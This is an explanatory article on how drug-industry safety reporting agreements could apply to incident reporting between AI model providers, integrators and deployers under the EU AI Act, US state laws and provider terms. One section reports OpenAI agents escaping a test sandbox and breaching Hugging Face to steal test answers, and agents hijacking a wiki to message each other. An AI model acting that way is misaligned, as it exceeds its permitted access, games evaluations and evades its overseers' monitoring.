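# Contractual safety reporting duties between AI model providers and deployers

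## How drug companies share safety reporting, and why AI suppliers face the same problem

A safety data exchange agreement is a contract between companies that share a medicine. It sets out which company collects reports of suspected harm, which one assesses them, which one sends them to regulators, and by when. The pharmaceutical industry relies on these contracts because several companies are often involved with the same drug, and any of them may receive a report of harm. Work on AI is similarly divided. The company that trains a model commonly supplies it to other companies, which build products on it and sell them to hospitals, banks and employers. If one of those products injures somebody, the organisation using it usually learns of the injury first, but much of the evidence about the cause is held by a supplier it may have no direct contract with. How far AI suppliers could copy the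 drug industry's contract depends on what it does for medicines and how similar the two situations are.

### One medicine, several companies

Drug companies share products for commercial reasons. A firm may license its drug to a partner that already sells in Japan. Two firms may split the cost of development, or market the same drug in one country under different brand names. A distributor may handle sales where neither has an office. Singer, Pileggi and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmacovigilance Agreements*, describe such partnerships as increasingly common. They cite 256 deals across the pharmaceutical and life sciences industries in 2021, up from at least 108 in 2020, though only 46 in the first half of 2022. Companies also outsource pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects once people are using them. The UK medicines regulator, MHRA (2018), describes companies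 that outsource anything from occasional advice to all of this work.

When companies license the same drug, reports of one bad reaction can reach several of them, because patients and doctors don't decide where to report based on the licensing deal. A patient may call the company named on the box while the doctor writes to a different company or publishes the case in a journal that several companies monitor. Some people report straight to the regulator. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, a study of the US Food and Drug Administration's database, describes how one event can arrive there twice when somebody reports it to both the agency and the manufacturer, because the manufacturer must forward its report to the agency.

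The law, meanwhile, makes the marketing authorisation holder, the company licensed to sell a medicine in a territory, responsible for safety reporting to that territory's regulator. Company A might hold the licence for a drug in the European Union while company B holds the licence for the same drug in Japan. If a doctor in Osaka tells B about a case of liver failure, A may also have to report the case to European authorities because it sells the same substance. A will miss any deadline for that report unless B passes the case on quickly, because A has no other way of knowing about it.

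Neither company can transfer that duty by contract. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which brought an international standard into effect in the EU in March 2026, makes the licence holder ultimately responsible for timely reporting, regardless of its contracts. According to the MHRA, the UK regulator, penalties fall on the holder even when a failure in a private contract was the root cause, and the MHRA does not arbitrate between the parties. Because the holder can be punished when its partner fails to pass on safety information, it has a strong reason to get the partner's promises in writing.

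### The parts of the agreement

TransCelerate BioPharma, an industry consortium, lists "pharmacovigilance agreement" and "safety data exchange agreement" as alternative names for the contract in its guide *PVA Process Map*. Medicines for Europe, the trade association for generic drug makers, explains in *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023) that EU practice calls for one when a marketing authorization holder subcontracts safety tasks or enters a partnership that directly or indirectly affects its safety monitoring. A clause or annex in a larger contract is enough. The association sees no need for an additional agreement if manufacturing procedures already require a manufacturer to forward any safety report it receives by accident.

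The companies mostly exchange individual case safety reports, each a standard record of one suspected harmful reaction in one patient. Their contracts usually cover the following matters.

| Part | What the companies settle |
|---|---|
| Roles | Who holds the licence in each territory, who files with each regulator, and who keeps the main safety database |
| Intake | How each company captures reports from patients, doctors, journals and digital channels |
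| Triage | Who checks that a report is valid, decides whether the reaction is serious, and judges whether the medicine may have caused it |
| Deadlines | How many days each company has to pass a report on, counting from day zero, the date that starts the clock |
| Exchange format | The electronic form and medical vocabulary that both companies use |
| Reconciliation | How often the companies compare records to find reports that one sent and the other never received or logged |
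| Audit | Who may inspect whose safety work, and which findings they must share |
| Termination | Who keeps the records, and who handles incoming reports during the handover |

Some of these parts have an official standard. For the exchange format, the European Medicines Agency points companies to E2B, an international electronic format, and MedDRA, a shared medical dictionary. Partners can negotiate much of the rest because, according to Singer and colleagues, the rules on sharing information between partners are unclear and differ between countries. In the 378 agreements they surveyed, the negotiated deadlines vary widely.

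The administrative rows of the table reflect problems that MHRA inspectors found. Some contracts had too little detail for the licence holder to manage the work it had handed over. Some companies moved safety data to a new contractor without enough planning, and as a result failed to submit cases properly. The MHRA therefore advises companies to write down who owns the data, how long each party keeps it, how the transfer will work and how they will settle disputes about safety decisions. It also suggests that licence holders keep their own copies of records, particularly unique ones, because a company that loses its contractor's database may have to rebuild it from scratch.

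### The AI supply chain and who sees what

AI products pass through a comparable series of hands. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) maps six groups of participants, from suppliers of computing infrastructure and data to the people at the end of the line. Five parties matter most when something goes wrong, and a hypothetical hospital shows how they fit together. The hospital uses a tool that drafts discharge letters. It is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A software company, the integrator, built the tool on somebody else's language model; EU law often treats such a company as the provider of the finished system. The model comes from a model provider, which develops it and supplies it to others, and the integrator buys access through a cloud reseller, which hosts the model on its own computers. The patient is the affected person.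 (Usage varies. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), for instance, "deployer" means the company that builds the model into a service.)

A letter then leaves out the patient's blood thinner, and the patient has a stroke. The patient knows about the stroke but may not know that software wrote the letter. The hospital has the medical record, the letter and the doctor who signed it, so it can establish what happened in the patient's care. It cannot tell why the model dropped the line, whether the model changed the week before, or whether other hospitals have seen the same omission. The integrator can inspect its own code and the instructions it sends to the model, and might discover that its software cut the record short. It cannot see how the model provider trained the model, and it will not hear about the stroke unless the hospital gets in touch. The model provider can compare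 model versions and look for the same failure among other customers. But even if it has a log of the exchange, nothing in the log distinguishes this letter from the others.

Cloud resellers further complicate safety reporting because their settings determine whether a log exists and who can read it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each model into accounts run by its own team, and the model provider has no access to the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers. However, AWS's *Data retention* settings let customers control whether AWS keeps prompts and answers, and one mode allows AWS to retain the data and share it with the model provider. Customers must accept that mode to use certain models. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* criticizes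 the change as a broken promise to regulated firms that had chosen Bedrock to keep their data away from model providers.

Those firms had a legitimate reason for wanting privacy. But if a customer has switched retention off, there may be no record of the exchange at AWS or the model provider after an accident, and the investigation then depends on whatever the integrator or the hospital saved. With a downloadable model, the integrator can examine the model's internals, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes of open-weight models, but the model provider has no logs to search from copies that run on other people's machines.

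*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", which Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2023, for how little a company can see beyond the firms it contracts with directly. Commercial secrecy is one cause. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives two others: a supplier may not know that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when several suppliers' components interact in use. Waiving confidentiality would not fix either. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* describes a content moderation service whose verdict sends a post either to other services that impose sanctions or out to wide distribution. A wrong verdict causes harm in systems the moderation company does not run.

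When information does pass along the AI supply chain, it tends to move one company at a time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this for the privacy assessments that EU law requires of some deployers. The deployer depends on information from the company that supplied the system, which depends on the model provider. Incident reports have to travel in the opposite direction. EU law already requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider of a serious incident before they inform the authorities, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains.

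Here the AI case looks harder than the drug case. Companies A and B sell the same substance, so once B forwards the case from Osaka, A can assess it with much the same knowledge as B. A model provider that receives the hospital's report still needs the integrator's settings to interpret it, and the hospital needs the model provider's findings to decide whether to keep using the tool. An AI agreement would have to require the parties to send explanations back down the supply chain as well as reports up it.

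### Differences between medicines and AI models

The largest difference between drugs and AI is that most AI products reach the market without anyone's permission. *Utilizing Advanced Technologies to Augment Pharmacovigilance Systems* explains that a medicine gets a licence only after its maker has established its safety, quality and efficacy. In many countries, regulators review AI-based medical devices before sale, but approval and licensing for AI in general remain proposals, which Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) review in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, along with criticisms of them. Without licensing, AI suppliers lack two things that drug safety agreements rely on. The first is a licence holder, a company that the regulator can name in advance and penalise. The second is an approved label. The European Medicines Agency counts a reaction as unexpected when the product's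 labelling does not list it, and companies give the highest priority for follow-up to cases that are both serious and unexpected. A model provider may publish known limitations, but no regulator has approved the list, so there is no agreed baseline for deciding which problems are unexpected.

AI models also change faster than drugs. The active substance in a tablet stays the same from year to year, but a provider can revise a hosted model while the product built on it keeps its name. Gailmard and colleagues also point to evidence that companies adapting a general model for their own purposes can unintentionally weaken its safety features. A report that omits the model's version and settings may describe a system that no longer exists by the time anyone investigates. Drug makers partly solve a related problem with batch numbers, and AI reports could include an equivalent if model providers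 tell their customers when the version changes.

Drug safety reporting covers deliberate misuse. The European Medicines Agency has companies record abuse, misuse and overdose even when no reaction followed, although they send such cases to regulators only where local rules require it. But drug reporting relies on patients and doctors who want to report. Someone who uses a model to defraud pensioners will want to hide it, and the pensioners will rarely know which model wrote the messages, so the companies that can monitor usage have to detect the misuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for violations of AWS's terms and those of model providers, with prompts and answers stored or reviewed in limited cases. An agreement that relied on complaints from deployers would miss much of this misuse.

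A drug company negotiates each agreement with a known partner. Singer and colleagues report that settling the deadlines alone often takes considerable effort, and that adding a third company makes the process more complex. A popular AI model may have thousands of business customers, most of them on standard terms, and its supplier can negotiate individually with only the largest. A standard text might work for the rest. The MHRA thinks templates can work well for data exchange between drug companies' safety systems, though it warns that outsourced services may need bespoke terms. The volume of reports could also be a problem, because even drug companies struggle to meet short deadlines for very widely used products and look to automation for help.

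The missing licence seems the most damaging of these differences. Companies could settle version numbers, usage monitoring and standard terms among themselves. But drug companies write these agreements because they face a penalty if a partner fails, and only the law can create that threat.

### What AI researchers have borrowed so far

Proposals to learn from drug safety are common in AI policy, but they borrow only the general idea of adverse event reporting, in which companies and the public report harm to government. Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring the main AI developers to report narrowly defined, severe events, and would take voluntary reports from integrators and users. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also recommend a government-run system. They come closer to the supply chain problem when they discuss flaws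 that outside researchers find. A technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so they want channels for sharing such findings with every company that may need to act, and they suggest that the same channels could be used to share adverse events.

The closest match to the drug agreement's contents is a list of contract terms in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a readiness guide for organisations outside the EU. It recommends clauses on incident notification, audit rights, record retention, model updates, cooperation with regulators and support after termination. It also states that a contract can divide tasks and liability but cannot change the role the law assigns to a company, a limit familiar to drug companies. The guide, however, draws its comparison with EU rules on outsourcing by financial firms, not with drug agreements.

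None of these works applies the safety data exchange agreement itself to AI. Some writers on AI advocate reporting harm to a public authority, a long-standing practice in medicine. The case for putting similar safety reporting terms in a model provider's contract with an integrator or deployer is inferred from drug companies' contracts with their partners.

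## What the law already requires of model providers, integrators and deployers

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report harm from general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws, which place the duty on model developers alone. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) also places duties on integrators and deployers.

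### What the EU counts as a serious incident

The AI Act's reporting rules depend on the term "serious incident". Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes in a client alert, defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
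- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for software that only gives advice or drafts text. A discharge letter that leaves out a blood thinner doesn't injure anyone until a doctor or patient relies on it. But the harm has to happen, so if a pharmacist notices the missing drug in time, there is no serious incident and nobody has to report the error.

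The duties on deployers and integrators apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, and an AI system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that those laws cover and that an outside body must assess before sale. Many medical devices that use AI qualify this way.

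The hospital's letter-drafting tool would probably fall outside both routes, because drafting letters is not an Annex III use and a tool that only drafts them may not be a medical device. Even if it were one, the AI Act would not require a report of the patient's stroke. Article 73, the main reporting rule, limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to the medical device rules' own reporting system. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

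Emergency dispatch is a clearer case, because Annex III covers it. Suppose an integrator builds software on another company's language model, and a fire brigade uses it to rank calls by urgency. The software ranks a house fire too low, so the fire engine arrives late and somebody dies.

### The deployer's report and the integrator's report

Under Article 26(5), the fire brigade must immediately inform the integrator, which is the system's provider. It must then inform any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that oversees products on sale. If the brigade cannot reach the integrator, the brigade itself takes on the reporting duty in Article 73.

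Otherwise that duty belongs to the integrator. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces the provision online as *Article 73*. The integrator must report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is 10 days when somebody has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. The days count from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a slow deployer may use up time that the integrator needs. An integrator that lacks the full facts may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

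The integrator must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is harder to apply to AI than to a physical machine. If the fire brigade's software calls a hosted model, the model provider can replace that model the morning after an incident. Article 73 binds the integrator but does not require the model provider to keep the old version.

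Information also has to go back to the deployer, in this case from the integrator to the fire brigade. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must correct, withdraw or disable it, and must tell deployers where applicable. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the risk.

The integrator's report goes to different authorities depending on who made the model. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, some reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. These are reports about high-risk systems where the same company or corporate group made both the system and its model, and reports about systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions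 include AI in products under Annex I and in critical infrastructure. The AI Office passes the information it receives to the authority in the provider's home country.

Reports about two failures of the same model could therefore go to different authorities. If the model provider sells its own recruitment tool, its report goes to the AI Office. If an integrator sells another tool built on the same model, its report goes to a national authority. The Commission should still receive both reports, since national authorities must notify it immediately of every serious incident. But Article 73 does not provide for any authority to inform the model provider about the integrator's case.

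### The model provider's report

Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Providers of other general-purpose models have no such duty.

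Article 55 gives no number of days. The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page describes it as voluntary. In Commitment 9 of that chapter, companies that sign the code promise a first report within these limits:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
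- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

Article 73 has no equivalent of the five-day limit, and the four harms in the Act's definition do not include cybersecurity breaches. Signatories also send updates until an incident is resolved, and a final report afterwards. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55, but it may choose another way to show compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

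In November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports. Its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal adds that the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps because a company worried about lawsuits has a reason to delay reporting.

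The time limits in Commitment 9 start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. In the fire brigade's case, the model provider might never find out, and so would never face a deadline, unless somebody told it about the fire.

### Whether anyone must tell the model provider

No provision of the AI Act requires the integrator to report incidents to the model provider. Article 26(5) requires the fire brigade to report to the integrator, and Article 73 requires the integrator to report to the authorities. Commitment 9 comes closest to filling the gap. It asks signatory model providers to look for incidents in outside sources and to make it easier for integrators, users and others to report to them, but it does not oblige integrators to report.

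The law requires more information to pass from providers to integrators than in the other direction, but it still doesn't require incident reports. Article 53 obliges providers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. A provider that discovered a dangerous weakness would presumably have to revise this documentation. But the duty concerns the model in general, and revising the documentation is a poor substitute for warning integrators that people have been hurt.

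Article 25(4) is the provision most like the drug industry's agreement. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The amended wording expressly names AI models. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release their models openly.

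Integrators must investigate and report serious incidents, so an agreement that did not provide for help after an incident would seem to fall short of Article 25(4). This is an interpretation, because the provision does not mention incidents. It also sets no time limit for the model provider to respond. The provision requires the model provider to help the integrator comply, but it does not require the integrator to tell the model provider what went wrong, or the model provider to warn other customers whose products may have the same fault.

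The European Union's amending regulation added breaches of Article 25(4) to the offences that carry fines. For a large company, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine is for failing to make the agreement, whereas a drug licence holder can be penalised for a partner's failure. This gives companies less incentive to make the agreement a good one, because they could meet a requirement for written terms with a page of generalities.

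A second provision covers a company that turns somebody else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to screen job applicants. That company becomes the system's provider under Article 25, and the original provider must cooperate with it. The 2026 amendments specify that this can include documentation, access for testing, and information on known limitations and "failure modes". The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, an exception that Article 25(4) does not contain.

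Each company therefore reports only on its own part of the chain. The deployer reports what happened where it used the system, the integrator reports on the system, and the model provider reports on the model if it knows that the model was involved. The Act leaves the link between integrator and model provider to a contract, and describes the contents of that contract only in general terms.

### What applies now and what has to wait

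Most of the chain does not yet apply. The amending regulation postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the duties in Articles 20, 25 and 26. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay is due to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

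Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the regulation did not change its date, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It seems to have no practical effect yet, for two reasons that the regulation does not state explicitly.

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, but the rules in Article 6 that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates. The revised Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before those dates, including all those on sale today, unless their design changes significantly from then on. The exemption does not extend to the Act's bans on certain practices. A regulator could perhaps argue that Article 6 works as a definition and can already be used to interpret Article 73, but Article 111(2) would remain an obstacle.

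Article 111(2) will still matter after 2027. According to the preamble, a company can keep selling units of the same type and model of system without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. For software built on a hosted model, it is unclear when the design has changed. An integrator might leave its own code alone while the model provider replaces the underlying model. If that counts as a significant change, the integrator could acquire reporting duties because of the provider's decision, and it would have to know about the replacement to realise this. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the fire brigade's, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

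The amendments moved machinery out of the main scheme and oblige the Commission to add matching requirements to machinery law, including ones that reflect Article 73, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit certain duties, including those in Article 25, where the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. The Commission could therefore remove the written-agreement requirement for some medical devices before it takes effect.

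The official guidance on Article 73 is also unfinished. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission only published a draft and a reporting form on 26 September 2025, as the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) records, and took comments until 7 November. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty partly as an early warning system that would let authorities spot harmful patterns in high-risk systems, but does not cover reports under Article 55. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December, so companies preparing contracts still have only the draft to work from. The amending regulation sets a new deadline of September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after sale, but none for the guidance on incidents.

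Article 55, by contrast, is in force. Its duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the postponement of the high-risk rules did not change that date. The Commission can now demand information, order corrective measures and fine model providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For now, model providers are the only companies in the chain with a reporting duty in force under the AI Act, although they are the furthest from the person harmed.

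### State laws in the United States

American laws also place the reporting duty on the model developer. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of "frontier" models, those that take the most computing to train, to report "critical safety incidents". SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, notes that California counts the computing used in retraining toward the total.

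Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that the three laws define critical safety incidents identically. The definition has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
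- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last category needs no injury, but it excludes behaviour that the developer designed a test to provoke.

In California, the developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York requires developers to report within 72 hours to an office in its Department of Financial Services. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In Illinois, development as well as deployment can bring a company under the law, according to Huxiu,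 though deployment still triggers the main disclosure duties in these state laws.

None of these rules would require a report about the fire brigade. The software made a bad ranking, but nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The hospital's discharge letter would not have to be reported either. The state laws cover disasters and models that resist their developers, but not the ordinary product failures that an integrator or deployer is most likely to see. They also don't require either company to tell the other about a failure. California lets members of the public report to the Office of Emergency Services, and a deployer could use that channel.

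Arnold and Llerena describe the contents of a required report as little more than the date and a brief summary. They want agencies to have the power to also ask how the company found the problem, how long it took to respond, and whether similar events had happened before.

No federal law appears to require AI companies in general to report incidents. Federal rules do cover some products, such as medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration requires hospitals to tell a device's manufacturer about deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, and requires manufacturers to report to the agency. When software counts as a device, these rules cover the first step of the reporting chain, from hospital to manufacturer, but they don't extend to the company that supplied the model inside it.

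### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 was an early test of these laws. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. Agents running on the models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

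Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, told the police and published a notice on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know whose. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A safety reporting clause in OpenAI's customer contracts would not have shortened that gap, because Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the attack. Contracts can require companies in a supply chain to report to each other, but people outside it depend on the law or on a company's goodwill.

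Whether OpenAI had to report to anybody is disputed. Arnold and Llerena think the American state laws arguably did not oblige it to. Three of the four reporting categories require physical injury or catastrophic harm, and there was none. The fourth is deception, and the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting past their restrictions and trying to pass the test with stolen answers. But they might only have been using every available means to complete the task, and public accounts do not show that they tried to hide what they were doing.

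Arnold and Llerena accept that the exclusion for tests probably does not apply, since OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their main doubt is whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, because Hugging Face suffered limited financial harm, far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. They also object that a government would need the details of an incident to judge whether it signalled higher risk, but the developer only has to supply them after the incident has been judged to do so.

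By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act. They note that OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office, but warn that similar incidents may not be reportable in future. Both pairs of lawyers could be right, since they are reading different statutes.

The harder disagreement is within EU law and concerns unreleased models. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. Huxiu bases the case against a duty on the Act's definitions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions seem to leave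 an unreleased model outside Article 55.

The law firm Weil also says that the Act does not cover a model used purely internally, unless the model is essential to providing a product or service or affects individuals' rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, goes further and argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house.

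Weil's exceptions do not clearly cover the Hugging Face case. A research model under test is not obviously essential to any product, and a break-in at a company affects individuals' rights only if, for example, it exposes their personal data. But it would be odd to exempt a model that attacked another company's servers just because its developer had not yet offered it for sale. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank cep has asked the Commission to clarify how the Act treats serious incidents that occur before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's disclosure to the AI Office does not show that the Act applies, because a company may report voluntarily or out of caution.

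In a second OpenAI case, researchers found that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September 2026 and filed an incident report with the Commission. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains why it is unclear which rule the report was meant to satisfy. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so neither the Act's definition nor the code's deadlines plainly apply. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

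TNW also points out that outside researchers discovered the wiki, not OpenAI or the AI Office. A duty that begins when the model provider becomes aware of an incident depends on the provider's own monitoring or on someone telling it. The Commission then sent requests for information about systemic risk to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other suppliers in August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

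### The reporting regimes side by side

The dates below describe the position on 5 December 2026.

| Regime | Who reports to whom | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer to integrator first, then to any importer or distributor and the national authority | Immediately | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Integrator to the national authority, or to the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally since 2 August 2026, but apparently without effect until the high-risk rules apply |
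| AI Act, Article 25(4) | No report; integrator and model provider agree in writing on information and help | None | Same dates as Article 26(5) |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 for new models; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Model providers that signed the code to the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with Article 55 |
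| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer to the state | California: 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life; New York: 72 hours | California since January 2026; New York from January 2027 |

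## What AI contracts and terms of service now say about incidents

The AI Act leaves the relationship between integrator and model provider to a written agreement. For most integrators, that agreement is the standard text they accepted when they opened an account. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms require each side to notify the other of certain events, but not of an injury caused by a model's answer. Other providers' terms may differ, and large customers can negotiate private ones.

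The OpenAI clauses described here come from the May 2025 edition of its services agreement. The current edition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. Extracts on ConductAtlas show that the newer edition keeps at least the exclusion of indirect damages and the customer's right to leave if an update makes the service materially worse. ConductAtlas dates Anthropic's commercial terms to 17 June 2025.

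### Breaches of personal data

The firmest deadline applies to personal data breaches. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) requires the company to notify the customer in writing within 48 hours of becoming aware of a breach. Anthropic must also investigate and, where it reasonably can, give the approximate number of people and records involved, the likely consequences and the measures it is taking. The notice does not count as an admission of fault. OpenAI (2025) promises to notify customers "without undue delay" but sets no limit in hours.

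These clauses contain much of what a drug safety agreement does: a triggering event, a deadline, and a duty to help the other company meet its own legal obligations. Both providers must also impose comparable data protection duties on subcontractors that handle the data, and they remain liable to the customer for those subcontractors' failures, within the contract's liability limits.

Some integrators make similar promises to their own customers. BRYTER, a software company that offers Anthropic's Claude model inside its product, accepts liability for Anthropic's data protection failures in its *Addendum Claude*. It also promises to tell customers without undue delay if Anthropic loses its certification under the Data Privacy Framework, which lets European companies send personal data to certified American companies.

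Much of this consistency comes from EU data protection law, which requires a company that processes personal data for another company to report breaches to that company. A supplier with European customers therefore needs such a clause.

The definition of a breach limits which safety incidents the clauses cover. Anthropic's definition covers a failure of Anthropic's security that leads to the loss, alteration or exposure of personal data. The 48-hour period would start if an intruder copied the hospital's discharge letters from Anthropic's servers, but not if the model left the blood thinner out of a letter, because nobody would have breached Anthropic's security. If an AI agent deleted patient files using a password the hospital had given it, that would probably fall outside the definition too, even though the hospital would have lost personal data.

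### Security breaches without personal data

Customers must report some security problems whether or not personal data is involved. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers must promptly notify the company if they believe their account has been compromised or is under an attack that may harm the service. OpenAI requires prompt notice of unauthorised access to the customer's account or to OpenAI's services, and neither company defines "promptly".

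The providers promise less in return. OpenAI's security measures, dated November 2024, describe a response plan for events that compromise the confidentiality, availability or integrity of its services, but they commit the company to notifying customers only of personal data breaches. If an intruder altered a model without touching personal data, OpenAI would not owe its customers a warning under that document. Anthropic's 48-hour promise would not cover that case either.

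Regulators may learn of a breach that customers never hear about. Providers that have signed the EU's code of practice must report the theft of a model's weights to the AI Office, but these contracts don't require them to tell the integrators whose products run on that model.

### Harm caused by a model's behaviour

Neither company's business terms require a customer to report an injury caused by a model's answer, or require the provider to warn other customers about the fault. Anthropic comes closest in its usage policy, where it asks people to "please notify us" of outputs they believe are inaccurate, biased or harmful. They can do so by email or with a thumbs-down button, and there is no deadline.

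OpenAI's reporting channels mainly concern breaches of its rules. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company responds to outside notices and user reports about content violations. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) let users report customised chatbots that break its usage policies. These channels suit somebody who has found a chatbot designed for fraud, but they are a poor fit for the hospital because its letter broke no rule.

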